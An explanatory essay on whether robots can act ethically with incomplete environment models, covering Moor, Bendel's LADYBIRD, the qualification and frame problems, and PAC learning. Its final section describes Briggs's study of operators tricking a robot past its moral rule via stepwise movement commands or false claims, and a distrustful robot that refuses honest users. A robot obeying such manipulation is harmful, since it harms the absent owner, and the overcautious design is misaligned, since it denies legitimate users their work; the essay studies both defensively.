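# Can robots act ethically when they cannot model their full operating environment?

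## What counts as acting ethically, and what is a robot's model of its environment?

Machine ethics, also called robot ethics, is the study of whether and how machines can make morally acceptable decisions. It draws on philosophy, computer science and robotics, and deals mainly with machines that work without constant supervision. *Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) calls such machines autonomous, meaning that they can, to some degree, carry out tasks in new surroundings without complete outside control. It defines an automated machine as one that only repeats a fixed task in a stable setting.

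A robot chooses its actions using an environment model, an internal representation of its surroundings and how they change. Engineers may write this model, or the robot may learn it from data, but either way it is incomplete. A care robot's model may include a patient, a bed and a glass of water but not the loose rug between them. Whether the robot can still act ethically depends on what "acting ethically" means and on what the model omits.

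### Four kinds of ethical machine

James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), distinguished four kinds of ethical agent, counting software as well as physical machines. The weakest kind is the ethical impact agent, whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. Moor's examples include a digital watch that helps its owner be on time and the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduce the need to exploit children as riders. Whether such a machine can act ethically depends on its effects, and almost any robot can have good effects.

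A machine's effects can change even when the machine does not. Moor describes a program with the millennium bug, which compares dates by the last two digits of the year. Its effects were good until 2000, when they became bad because the program had no representation of the century.

An implicit ethical agent has safety or security considerations built into its design. A cash machine checks the available funds before it pays out, and a warning device in an aircraft alerts the pilot when the ground or another plane is close. Moor calls these designed reflexes. The cash machine doesn't need to understand why theft is wrong, but the engineers of such agents need to have foreseen the situations in which the reflex has to work.

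Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor describes them as acting from ethics, not merely according to it. His example is Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act. Such a robot must find the morally relevant facts and apply general principles to them, so a gap in its environment model bears directly on whether it can act ethically. Moor thought the lack of common-sense knowledge was probably the most serious objection to robot ethics, because the computers of 2009 worked best in well-defined domains. He replied that such robots might still do well enough in a limited set of situations.

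A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, the capacity of mental states to be about something. Normal adult humans are the standard example. Whether a robot could be a full ethical agent is a metaphysical question that a better environment model would not answer. A poor model would not rule the robot out, since humans also act on partial knowledge. Moor advised aiming for explicit agents because he considered full agency too high a target and implicit agency too low.

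The border between implicit and explicit agents is disputed. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, himself allowed that the difference may sometimes be one of degree. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, object that he draws the border by how a machine reasons internally, which outsiders can hardly inspect in a complex system. They propose two conditions that an observer can check. First, some theory of which actions count as ethical must partly predict the machine's behaviour, and must do so better than any other known theory. Second, it must be impossible for anyone to guarantee that the machine will always choose an action that the theory counts as ethical.

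Their example is a robotic floor cleaner in a home with a toddler and a staircase. If the engineers can enumerate the environment and show, computation by computation, that the robot never pushes the toddler down the stairs, they can give the buyer a guarantee. The robot is then an implicit agent, and any such push is a defect for which people are responsible. In an open environment, the engineers cannot prove this. They can offer only a theory of how the robot responds to different situations according to some model. That theory implies that the robot would generally avoid pushing toddlers down stairs.

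The proposal oddly implies that a robot that reasoned about harm so dependably that its maker could guarantee the result would no longer count as an explicit agent. Moor's version avoids this, but requires examining the machine's internal workings. Under either version, a proof of good behaviour holds only for the environment that somebody has enumerated, and a real house contains things that were left out.

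### What the model contains and what it can lack

A robot cleaning supermarket aisles may pass an elderly customer walking with a cane. Hutler and colleagues mention such a case because knocking the cane away could cause serious injury, whereas a small vacuum cleaner that bumps into someone's toe does no real harm. The robot's model needs to include objects, such as the shelf, the cane and the customer, and their properties, such as position, speed and size. It must also predict what will happen to the cane if the robot moves forward, and represent other agents as agents, because the customer may step aside or may not have heard the robot coming.

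One member of that team is developing a "harm ontology", a systematic catalogue of possible harms stored as a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts). Computer vision identifies objects and their attributes, as well as the people in the scene and their particular vulnerabilities, and the graph links both to the same potential hazards. The system infers danger from how an object's attributes could affect a particular person, so it treats no object as dangerous in itself. A robot could therefore recognise everything in the aisle correctly and still miss the harm because its graph didn't link a cane to its owner's balance.

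An environment model can fall short in three ways, which differ in what the robot and its engineers can do about them.

The mildest gap in a model is an unknown value. The model has a variable for the quantity, but the robot lacks a reliable reading of it, for example when a pillar hides part of the aisle. Because the variable exists, the robot can register its uncertainty and slow down or look again.

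An omitted quantity has no place in the model, although the model represents the thing it belongs to. The cleaning robot, for example, may represent the floor but have no variable for how slippery it is. Engineers often omit quantities on purpose. In *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines* (2016), Oliver Bendel discusses a car that brakes for animals and for large objects. He notes that something as small as a nail could do considerable damage, but that leaving out some influences may be reasonable to keep the complexity manageable. The car's model has no blank field to mark such an omission, but its engineers can record it.

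A category is missing when the robot's model does not include the relevant kind of fact at all. Hutler and colleagues want their catalogue of harms to include emotional, financial and reputational harms as well as physical ones. A robot whose catalogue listed only bodily injuries could not make even an uncertain estimate of humiliation, and a better camera would not help until someone extended the catalogue.

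A robot can handle an unknown value more easily than a factor missing from its model. Let h(a, x) be the harm that action a causes when some quantity has the value x. A robot that does not know x can still calculate the expected harm of a by summing P(x) · h(a, x) over all possible values of x, where P(x) is the probability of each. Now suppose the harm also depends on a factor z outside the model, so that the correct expression is h(a, x, z). The robot still uses h(a, x), which reflects whatever values of z prevailed when the engineers wrote the model or collected the data. If z changes, the result can be badly wrong without the robot becoming any less confident in it. Omitted quantities and missing categories both produce this error. Both are unmodelled factors, meaning things that affect an outcome, or its moral character, and that the environment model does not represent.

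### LADYBIRD, a vacuum cleaner that spares insects

The robot vacuum cleaner illustrates all of these gaps. An ordinary one sucks up whatever lies in its path, including beetles and spiders. In 2014 Bendel published a design study for one that would spare ladybirds. *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) describes three ways to recognise them. Colour sensors detect the insect's red or yellowish colour, pattern recognition measures the size and spacing of the spots on its wings, and image recognition identifies the whole animal or its species. Bendel wants to combine these methods because a piece of pizza can also be red and have spots.

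A decision tree, meaning a branching sequence of yes-or-no questions, turns the readings into behaviour. It starts from the activity of vacuuming and first asks whether anything lies in the robot's path. If so, the next question is whether it is an animal. For an animal, the robot checks size and type. A cat is too large to be at risk from the nozzle, but a ladybird is small enough, so the robot stops for it and, if necessary, informs the user. For a lifeless object, the robot considers other factors. Bendel annotates the questions with the reasons for them, some moral and others concerned with cost or safe operation.

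In Moor's terms, this makes LADYBIRD an implicit ethical agent. It stops by reflex, and the moral reasons for stopping are in notes that the developers read but the robot does not process. Bendel calls it a "simple moral machine", meaning a system that follows a few simple rules in the standard situations it was developed for.

Suppose that a ladybird is sitting half under the fringe of a rug. The decision tree includes a question about whether a ladybird is there, and the correct answer is yes, but the robot's sensors return only a weak signal, so the value is unknown. Bendel's trees have only "Yes" and "No" branches, so a doubtful reading has to go down one of them. Bendel lists uncertain measurements among the criticisms of his method and suggests using Bayesian networks instead, which work with probabilities.

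Whether the robot uses a decision tree or a probabilistic calculation can determine what happens to the insect. If the signal implies a 10% chance of a ladybird, a tree that returns "Yes" only when the chance is above 50% sends the robot forward. A probabilistic calculation also counts how bad each mistake would be. If the owner regards a dead ladybird as twenty times as bad as a needless pause, the expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2 pauses from going forward and at most one pause from stopping, so the robot stops. An insect that gives no signal is harder to protect, because the robot would need some other reason to treat rug fringes as places where insects may be.

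*Passive, Active, and Proactive Systems and Machines for the Protection and Preservation* (Bendel, 2022) describes a later project with the same difficulty: HAPPY HEDGEHOG, a prototype lawnmower with a thermal camera. Its developers trained it on more than 300 pictures of hedgehogs, and it easily detected hedgehogs in the laboratory. Bendel expects animals facing away from the camera, tall grass and dirty lenses to cause trouble in real gardens.

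With its full set of sensors, the robot could correctly classify a spider in plain view and still suck it up. The 2017 paper gives LADYBIRD an exception for spiders, woodlice and flies because some owners vacuum specifically to get rid of them, and Bendel admits that this contradicts the animal-friendly approach. In 2022 he mentions the exception only as a possibility, and notes that spiders are beneficial predators that may become collateral damage of such a design.

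The tree represents the spider's size and type but omits the good the spider does by eating pests and any suffering the suction might cause. Bendel leaves the moral choice to the market. Customers with different views can have a different version, and labels can tell them what each version spares. This is a fair way to tell buyers about the omission, but it does not show that the omission is justified.

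The machine that a team of three built at Bendel's school in 2017 has a larger gap. The team had too little time and experience for image or pattern recognition, so it fitted only a colour sensor. According to Bendel, the prototype recognises an "abstracted ladybug" and stops in front of it. Because it detects only colour, it cannot tell a brown spider from a brown crumb. It therefore has no working category for spiders, which the design exempts from protection.

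Some situations never occur to the designer. For example, a resident might scatter insecticide along the skirting board. If the robot found a ladybird in the powder, it would stop in front of it as intended and leave it there to die. The robot would have answered every question in the tree correctly, but the tree has no category for poison or for cases where leaving an animal alone harms it. An engineer could add a question about powder, or about any other example someone mentions, but Bendel recommends limiting a tree to a manageable number of questions, which he puts at 10 to 20. He also writes that moral machines act in open worlds that their designers must partly close, and he does not claim that his trees are complete.

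### Origins of the question

The concern is older than household robots. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, argued after the Second World War against the military use of learning machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) discussed machines that develop strategies their programmers did not foresee. One example is a machine that learns to win a war game whose rules for victory do not match what the country wants. It could win on points while sacrificing the country's survival. The omission is in the scoring rather than in the machine's model of the battlefield, but it has the same effect as an unmodelled factor because the machine's calculations leave out something that matters.

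Cordeschi and Tamburrini (2005), in *Intelligent machines and warfare*, took up Wiener's argument and connected the ethics of robots to the philosophy of science. They examined what machines can reliably learn from examples, and the *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") conditions attached to models of adaptive behaviour. Tamburrini returns to this second concern when he argues that nobody can list a robot's normal conditions in full.

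## Why can the normal conditions for a robot not be listed in full?

*Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) describes a guarantee to a robot's buyer as a promise that the robot will behave in a certain way if normal operating conditions hold. Every promise about a robot has this form, even when the maker leaves the condition out. For example, a maker who promises that a household robot steers around people means that it does so when its battery is charged, its sensors work and no blanket is covering it.

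Guglielmo Tamburrini (2009), in *Robot ethics*, uses the example of a robot crossing a living room to illustrate the difficulty of listing a robot's normal conditions. Friction with the floor helps determine the robot's path, so a carpet or spilled water can send it somewhere else even though its program hasn't changed. He treats these as disturbing factors, circumstances that break the normal conditions and so change the robot's behaviour.

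A small amount of water on the floor can make a robot's model of its own position wrong. Suppose a robot has two wheels 30 cm apart and measures distance by counting their turns. One wheel slips and covers 5 cm less floor than its counter registers. This turns the robot by 5/30 of a radian, or about 9.5 degrees, and 3 metres further on it is half a metre to one side of the position in its model. Instead of crossing empty floor, it could hit the feet of someone asleep in an armchair. A gyroscope would detect the turn, but it would not help if both wheels slipped equally and the robot travelled straight but less far than its counters registered.

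Some of these conditions appear in manuals. iFixit's *Le ruote o la ruota girevole sono bloccate*, an Italian repair guide, names high carpet edges, loose cables and rug fringes among the things that stop robot vacuum cleaners, and advises owners to check the manual for the highest obstacle their model can cross. Other conditions are harder to express as a single figure. Scientific American (2009) reported that walking robots struggled when they stepped from a hard surface onto sand, because sand pushes back on a foot partly like a solid and partly like a fluid. Listing "enough friction" as a condition would not have covered this.

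Guaranteeing that a robot will act acceptably requires a longer list of normal conditions, N, than guaranteeing how it will move. In the LADYBIRD case, the insecticide powder doesn't change what the robot does, so an engineer who looked only for disturbing factors would not list it. A moral guarantee has to cover both the circumstances that change the robot's behaviour and those that make the same behaviour wrong.

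### McCarthy's qualification problem

Computer scientists met the same difficulty in logic. In 1960 John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a program that would store common-sense knowledge as logical sentences and act when it could deduce that it should. Such a program needs sentences that state when an action succeeds. In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy explained why these are hard to write. Crossing a river in a rowboat, for example, requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Each added requirement makes the rule harder to apply, and anyone can still think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

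He illustrated it with a well-known puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that holds two, and if the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they eat them. A program can solve the puzzle by tracking how many missionaries, cannibals and boats are on the starting bank. These numbers start at 3, 3 and 1 and reach 0, 0 and 0 after eleven crossings.

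McCarthy then imagines a solver who refuses to accept the spirit of the puzzle. The solver suggests walking to a bridge, since nobody has said there isn't one. When the questioner rules out bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter and then a winged horse. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak, have no oars or be swallowed by a sea monster. The three numbers cannot represent bridges, leaks or monsters. They form an environment model, and McCarthy points out that the puzzle's wording does not logically imply that this model is correct.

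Someone reading a robot's manual might accept that the floor must be dry and the carpets flat, and then ask about marbles, low sun shining into the camera, or a cat that rides on top of the robot. The maker can add each of these to the list, but there will always be more conditions to add.

McCarthy described the number of qualifications as impractical and implausible, but this does not prove that no complete list could exist. The guarantee that Dyrkolbotn and colleagues describe requires a full list of what the environment contains. Programmers can write that list for a chess program or a simulated room because they decide what is in it. The contents of a real home, however, depend on what residents, visitors and the weather bring in.

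A maker could try to guarantee B by stating a sufficient set of conditions instead of listing every exception, but even that is difficult. "The robot is alone in a sealed, level, empty room" comes close, but the floor could still be wet, and each added restriction excludes more of the homes where people would want the robot. Engineers can also alter the surroundings until they fit the model, though this has its own drawbacks.

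### Unfinished lists and untestable clauses

Suppose the manual lists three conditions under which the robot will not run into anyone: the floor is dry, the carpets are flat and the battery has charge. An owner can test this claim, but one unlisted disturbing factor is enough to make it false. For example, the robot could skid on marbles and hit someone even though all three conditions hold.

The maker could write instead that the robot will not run into anyone provided nothing interferes. No accident can refute this, because the maker can blame every accident on interference. McCarthy wrote that, taken literally, such a statement seems to assert only that "a tool can be used for its intended purpose unless it can't". He thought it was still useful because it suggests making a plan that involves the tool. That may be enough for a robot to start acting, but it doesn't tell a buyer how often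 the robot will hit someone, or in what kind of home. A promise that lists its conditions also becomes irrefutable if the list ends with "and nothing else interferes".

Cordeschi and Tamburrini took up this problem of *ceteris paribus* conditions. One way to give the clause some content is to require independent evidence of the interference. If the maker blames a puddle, an investigator must be able to find evidence of it beyond the accident itself. An accident with no discoverable cause would then count against the maker. This rule is sensible for an inquiry, but the owner needs to know before an accident which circumstances count as interference, and the rule does not specify them.

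### Default reasoning

People assume that a boat will work without first checking for sea monsters, and they change their minds if they notice a leak. Default reasoning is an attempt to give programs the same ability. It requires departing from ordinary logic, in which a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when someone adds more facts. Logicians call this property monotonicity. If a robot can prove from what it knows that a route is passable, it can still prove it after learning of a puddle there, even if the new fact contradicts the conclusion.

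McCarthy's alternative, circumscription, allows a program to conjecture that the only things with a certain property are those that must have it, given the known facts. Let A(P) be the known facts, which mention a property P. Circumscription adds this formula for every property Φ:

[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

The part in square brackets is true when Φ fits all the known facts about P and applies only to things that have P. In that case, the formula implies that nothing outside Φ has P.

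For a robot, P(x) might mean "route x is impassable". Suppose the robot knows only that a sofa makes route 1 impassable. If Φ(x) means "x is route 1", the part in brackets is true, so the robot concludes that no other route is impassable and takes route 2. Now suppose it detects a puddle on route 2 and has a rule that puddles make routes impassable. By the same reasoning, it now concludes that only routes 1 and 2 are impassable, withdrawing its earlier conclusion without contradicting itself.

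This lets a robot act before anyone has finished the list, but McCarthy stressed that the conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. He called circumscription a rule of inference in puzzles but a rule of conjecture in real life. A robot that fails to detect the puddle, or has no rule about puddles, will take route 2 just as it would on a dry floor.

Designers also have to choose what the robot assumes by default. Assuming as few impassable routes as possible makes the robot optimistic. They could instead apply circumscription to "safe", so that the robot treated every route as unsafe unless its facts implied otherwise. But it would then need a rule stating when a route is safe, and that rule would need the same endless list of conditions. McCarthy mentions a more cautious program that looks for further facts before carrying out its plan. He doesn't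 specify how long it should look, which should depend on what could go wrong. For example, a robot carrying boiling water past a child has reason to look for longer than one carrying a newspaper.

### Promising a probability

The maker could instead promise that the robot will avoid people on 99.9% of crossings, with the marbles and the cat falling within the remaining 0.1%. McCarthy rejected a similar appeal to probability. He doubted that a situation like the one in the puzzle has a probability at all, which makes the probability of a bridge given that situation hard to take seriously. He also observed that people settle on the normal interpretation before they think of bridges or monsters, let alone assign them probabilities. People have to list the possibilities before they can calculate probabilities, and usually nobody has listed the strange ones.

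His doubt that such probabilities exist is less of a problem for a mass-produced robot than for a riddle. A maker can place 1,000 robots in 1,000 homes for a month and count the collisions. If the robots make 100,000 crossings and hit someone on 50 of them, the estimated collision rate is 0.05% per crossing. That figure includes collisions from causes nobody had thought to list, and other people can test it, so it is a better basis for a promise than an unfinished list or an untestable clause.

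The estimate still depends on which homes were in the trial and the month it ran. A trial in July, for example, would include no Christmas trees with cables trailing across the floor. The maker can therefore promise a collision rate of 0.05% only "in conditions like those of the trial", and nobody can list all the ways the conditions must be alike.

A robot could also set aside some probability for "something else", a category for whatever its designers left out. This would make the robot less confident but would give it little help in choosing an action. To compare going forward with stopping, it would have to multiply that probability by the harm each action would then cause, and it has no estimate of that harm. Stopping is best if the missing factor is a child behind a curtain, but it could be the worst choice if the robot is blocking a corridor during a fire.

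### What a learning guarantee assumes

Engineers may not need to write down N. From thousands of examples of floors it can and cannot cross, a robot could learn the effects of water and carpets without anyone listing them. A branch of learning theory offers mathematical guarantees for this kind of learning, and its assumptions show how much of N is still needed.

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning in 1984. In this theory, a program must choose a rule from a class H of candidate rules. It receives examples with the correct answers, all drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution. The error of a rule is the probability that it gives a wrong answer on a new example from that distribution. The program must have a probability of at least 1 − δ of choosing a rule with an error of at most ε. "Probably" refers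 to δ and "approximately" to ε. H is PAC-learnable if some program can do this for every distribution and every ε and δ above zero, using a reasonable amount of computation.

Suppose that H is finite and contains a fully correct rule, and that the program always chooses a rule that fits all its examples. Then the following number of examples, n, is enough:

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

In the proof, a bad rule is one with an error above ε. It gives the right answer on a random example with probability below 1 − ε, and on all n with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| · e^(−εn). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for n gives the bound.

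For example, a robot that can distinguish 20 floor textures has 2^20, or about a million, possible rules for labeling each texture "safe" or "unsafe". With ε = δ = 0.01, the bound is (13.86 + 4.61) / 0.01, so about 1,847 examples suffice. After seeing that many random patches of floor, the robot has at least a 99% chance of learning a rule that mislabels no more than 1% of patches, even though nobody has explained what makes a floor safe.

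Marino and Tamburrini doubt that a maker could certify a real robot in this way, because the theory's assumptions may not hold in practice. One assumption is that H contains rules arbitrarily close to the correct one. They ask how anyone could verify this for a program that learns to recognise tigers from pictures, when nobody can state the correct rule. If polished wood is safe for the floor robot when dry but unsafe when wet, every rule that considers only texture is wrong about some patches. When all the wooden patches in the training examples are dry, the program can still find a rule that fits the examples perfectly, and the robot will then drive onto wet wood. Wetness is an omitted quantity, as described in the previous section, and more examples of dry floors would not reveal it.

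The theory also assumes that every training example has the right label, which is often unrealistic. Other versions of the theory relax both assumptions, but they need more examples and give weaker guarantees. The program comes close to the best rule in H, which may still be a poor rule.

Marino and Tamburrini add that some simple classes of rules are not PAC-learnable, such as rules of the form "either all of these conditions hold or all of those do". This result, by Leonard Pitt and Valiant, is a smaller obstacle than it sounds because it concerns computing time, not the number of examples needed, and applies only to programs that must state their answer in the same form as the original rule.

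The errors that the guarantee permits matter more for ethics. Marino and Tamburrini point out that PAC learning does not rule out rare but disastrous errors, even when all its assumptions hold. Suppose one of the 20 textures is the edge at the top of a staircase, which accounts for 1 in 5,000 patches. The chance that 1,847 random patches include no such edge is (1 − 1/5,000)^1,847, or about 69%. In that case, the program would have no evidence about staircases and might label them safe. This mistake would add only 0.02 percentage points to the error rate, far below the permitted 1%.

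Another rule's only mistake is to label a harmless patterned rug unsafe. If the rug accounts for 0.9% of patches, this rule makes 45 times as many errors as the staircase rule. But if each of its errors causes only a needless pause, while a fall downstairs is as bad as 1,000 pauses, the rug rule's expected harm equals 0.009 pauses per patch and the staircase rule's equals 0.2, about 22 times as much. Engineers can weight each error by the harm it causes, but they then need a figure for every harm, including those they have not thought of.

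Many practical learning methods have no PAC guarantee. Engineers train the system on one set of examples, test it on another, and take a good test score as evidence that it will do well on cases it hasn't met. Marino and Tamburrini note that this assumes the chosen training and test examples are representative.

A good score can mislead when a rule overfits its training examples, which means that another rule in the class fits them no better but does better over all cases. Marino and Tamburrini cite an experiment from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) that tested ID3, a method that learns decision trees, on five tasks with noisy data. Overfitting reduced accuracy by 10–25% on most of them. A separate test set exposes some overfitting, but a rule can overfit the test set too, for instance when engineers try many versions and keep the one that scores highest on it.

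Engineers cannot tell whether the examples are representative by studying the examples alone, because the answer also depends on the homes the robot will enter. If they collected their pictures in one city in summer, they can check for differences they think of, such as winter light or thicker carpets. To check every difference that matters, they would need the list they hoped to avoid by using learning. They are therefore assuming, without proof, that normal conditions will resemble the examples. With that assumption included, the floor robot's guarantee would be that if a home resembles the training homes in every way that matters, the robot will probably be right about nearly all of the floor.

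Marino and Tamburrini connect this to the problem of induction, which is how to justify inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones. They think the hypothesis that the data are representative is about as hard to justify as the inductive conclusions of human learners and scientists. If so, a robot's maker is in principle no worse off than a scientist, and the lack of proof does not by itself make the promise unreasonable. But scientists can revise a theory when it fails, whereas a care robot's failed prediction may injure someone before anyone can correct the robot.

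*Learning robots interacting with humans* (Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini, 2008) applies the argument to personal robots more broadly, including those that use reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error from rewards. This method needs no labelled examples, but its success also depends on correct assumptions about the environment. Those assumptions are conjectures, which limits how well anyone can predict or control what the robot does around people. Whether this leaves nobody responsible for an accident is a separate dispute. Large pretrained models draw on far broader data, but whether those data are representative is again a question, now on a larger scale. Santoro and colleagues propose research on harmful errors in particular, so that engineers can anticipate them and deal with them selectively. For the floor robot, engineers would deliberately test staircases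 instead of waiting for one to appear among the random patches.

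## Why can a sound moral rule fail when the robot misses a relevant fact?

Suppose a care robot follows the rule "never leave a patient's medicine out of reach". Its environment model includes a bedside table with a box of pills on it. A nurse asks the robot to move the table to the window. The robot does so, and the patient can no longer reach the pills. The rule was sound and the model contained every fact the robot needed, but the robot did not work out that moving the table would also move the pills.

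This failure is an instance of the frame problem, the problem of working out what an action changes, and which facts bear on it, without checking everything. The qualification problem is a separate one, about what an action needs in order to succeed. Researchers have largely solved the frame problem as a technical difficulty in logic, but philosophers still dispute the broader difficulty about relevance that goes by the same name.

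### Stating what an action leaves unchanged

The technical difficulty goes back to *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969). The paper describes a program that, like the one McCarthy proposed in 1960, would act on what it could deduce, so it needed sentences describing the effects of each action.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the problem with two sentences about the effects of actions. One says that an object has a certain colour after someone paints it that colour, and the other says that an object is in a certain place after someone moves it there. Suppose a red object starts in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that there is now a blue object in the garden, but by ordinary logic only its position follows, because the two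 sentences don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour.

The obvious remedy is to add frame axioms, which state what an action does not change, such as "moving an object leaves its colour as it was". But with M actions and N kinds of fact, a programmer needs almost M × N of them, because most actions leave most facts unchanged. A robot with 20 actions and 100 kinds of fact has 2,000 such pairs. If each action changes three kinds of fact, 60 pairs need no frame axiom and the other 1,940 do. Giving the robot one more action could require another 100.

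In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson proposed that a planning program should assume that an action changes only what its definition mentions. The robot then needs only 20 lists of effects. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), objected that nobody can do just one thing. If he carries a plate of turkey to a table and the definition of carrying mentions only the plate, the program's model still has the turkey in the kitchen. The care robot made the same kind of error with the pills. A programmer can patch the definition, but Dennett expected each patch to create other problems.

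Later researchers treated "things stay as they are" as a default that a program can withdraw when it has evidence of a change. Circumscription, described in the previous section, can express this by assuming as few changes as possible. In 1987, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a simple case in which this fails. Someone loads a gun, waits, then fires it at a man, who presumably dies. But a program that only minimises changes can equally well conclude that the gun became unloaded during the wait and the man survived. Both outcomes involve one departure from the default, so counting departures doesn't favour the right one.

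Logicians have since found several ways around this. In Raymond Reiter's approach, a programmer writes one sentence for each kind of fact: the fact is true after an action if the action made it true, or if it was already true and the action did not make it false. This takes 100 sentences instead of 2,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

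The solution is only as good as the list of causes the programmer supplies. For the care robot, the programmer might write that the pills stay within reach unless someone picks them up and takes them away. The robot would then validly infer that the pills stay within reach when the table is moved, because the programmer did not list moving the table as a way of moving the pills.

### Dennett's three robots

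Dennett explained the broader problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has its spare battery in a locked room with a time bomb. R1 finds the room and the key, and plans to pull out the wagon that holds the battery. It gets the wagon out before the bomb goes off, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1's model included that fact, but R1 had not inferred that the bomb would come out with the battery.

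Its designers therefore build R1D1, the "robot-deducer", which works out the side effects of a plan before acting on it. R1D1 considers the same plan and proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes while R1D1 is proving that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels on the wagon.

The designers give the next robot, R2D1, a method for labelling each implication as relevant or irrelevant, so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. R2D1 sits motionless outside the room. When the designers shout at it to do something, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications. It is still adding irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore when the bomb goes off again.

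R2D1 saves no work by labeling implications, because it has to examine each one first. Dennett concluded that a robot must ignore most of what it knows without examining it, and still ignore the right things. Adding rules about relevance does not achieve this in a system that works by deduction. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky had pointed out that each added rule lets the system prove more, so it would still derive all the useless conclusions, along with new ones stating that they are irrelevant.

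A robot with better information could still miss the relevant fact. Dennett imagines an R1D1 that has the correct probability of every detectable effect of its actions. It assigns a probability of 0.7864 to the wheels making an audible noise and 0.997 to the bomb staying on the wagon when the wagon moves. R1D1 still has to find the second probability, which is the one that matters, among all the others in time. Perfectly representative training data would therefore solve the problem of induction for a robot but could still leave it with the frame problem.

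Many programs update only the facts that an action obviously affects, a shortcut McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard and updates the cup's location. If a spoon was in the cup, the robot's record of the spoon's location is now wrong. This hardly matters for a spoon, but the same shortcut could leave a hospital robot with a wrong record of where a used needle is.

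Which facts are relevant depends on the robot's task. The empty space the cup leaves on the shelf is irrelevant when the robot is making tea, but it is the reason for moving the cup when the robot is cleaning the cupboard. An engineer might try to list the relevant facts for each task, but the robot would still need to recognise its context to know which list applies. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to a regress, because the robot can recognise a context only by picking out relevant features, and which features are relevant depends on a wider context. Jerry Fodor, also a philosopher, argued that no fact can be excluded in advance, since any fact could turn out to bear on an action.

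The robot's main obstacle is identifying which facts are relevant, not the size of its memory. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody has to supply those two words. A robot would have to work out for itself that bananas and mandolins were relevant.

McDermott replied that people also overlook consequences they have all the information they need to foresee, as novice chess players do. Dennett agreed that human planning is sloppy, and suggested that people make up for it by remembering other people's blunders and checking their progress often. A robot could copy the second habit. If R1 had pulled the wagon a few centimetres and looked again, it could have seen the bomb moving too. Fodor answered that human fallibility does not explain how to decide what to consider and what to leave out. That is true, but McDermott's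 point still lowers the standard for a robot. It needs to notice what a competent person would notice, which is difficult but far less demanding than noticing everything.

### Briggs's can-tower robot

In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012), Gordon Briggs applied the frame problem to ethics. He argued that earlier work had concentrated on choosing the right action once someone had stated the moral problem clearly, for example by telling the machine whether a soldier is surrendering. To isolate the earlier step of identifying the moral problem, he imagined a robot whose ethics are so simple that they cannot cause a mistake.

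The robot, M1, is in a room with several coloured towers of soda cans. Its only moral rule is that it must not knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone who is absent, and the operator owns the others. When the operator orders M1 to knock down the red tower, M1 refuses. The operator then uses simple movement commands to position M1 in front of the red tower and tells it to go straight, and M1 drives into the tower.

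M1's ethical component always forbids an action when the predicted consequences include the fall of somebody else's tower. But for the command "go straight", the only consequence it receives is that M1 will be further forward, so it permits the action. Suppose the prediction component fails to predict the fall for 5% of the commands that would bring down the red tower. M1 will carry out those commands however good its moral rule is.

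A programmer can tell M1 that driving forward will knock down a tower directly ahead. But Briggs asks what happens if the red tower is hidden behind another one, or if a neighbouring tower would topple into it. If M1 can also throw things, move towers and repaint them, the programmer's task becomes what he calls "a nightmare". Checking every possible trick could also paralyse the robot, as happened to R1D1. Briggs gives the example of a robotic weapon that, while an enemy is attacking, calculates millions of ways its operators might be misusing it.

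A cruder rule would deal with some of these cases. If M1 refused to go within a metre of the red tower, it would not drive into the tower, whatever words the operator used. But it could still throw a can at the tower from across the room, and it could not go near the tower even when it had a good reason to, such as picking up broken glass.

Briggs's operator can also give the robot false information. GI-1 (GI stands for "gullible idiot") believes everything the operator says. When the operator claims that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green, GI-1 knocks the tower down. This trick fails on GI-2, which trusts its sensors over the operator's word. The operator then says that the owner has just given him the red tower, and GI-2 knocks it down. A better camera would not let GI-2 check this claim, because ownership is not visible.

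The next model, GI/PS-1, adds a "paranoid skeptic" that stops believing the operator after an unethical order. Nobody manages to deceive it, but honest users find it unusable. One of them has only forgotten which tower is which, but he cannot explain the mistake because the robot no longer believes anything he says.

Briggs concludes that a robot must distinguish a deliberate violation from an accidental one. It could find out whether the operator knows the rule, whether he realises that his command will knock over the red tower, and whether he still wants the robot to obey. For example, M1 could object that going straight would knock over the tower, and the operator might apologise and withdraw the command. Briggs admits that this is hard to do reliably, since the robot has to judge the operator's honesty partly from his own answers.

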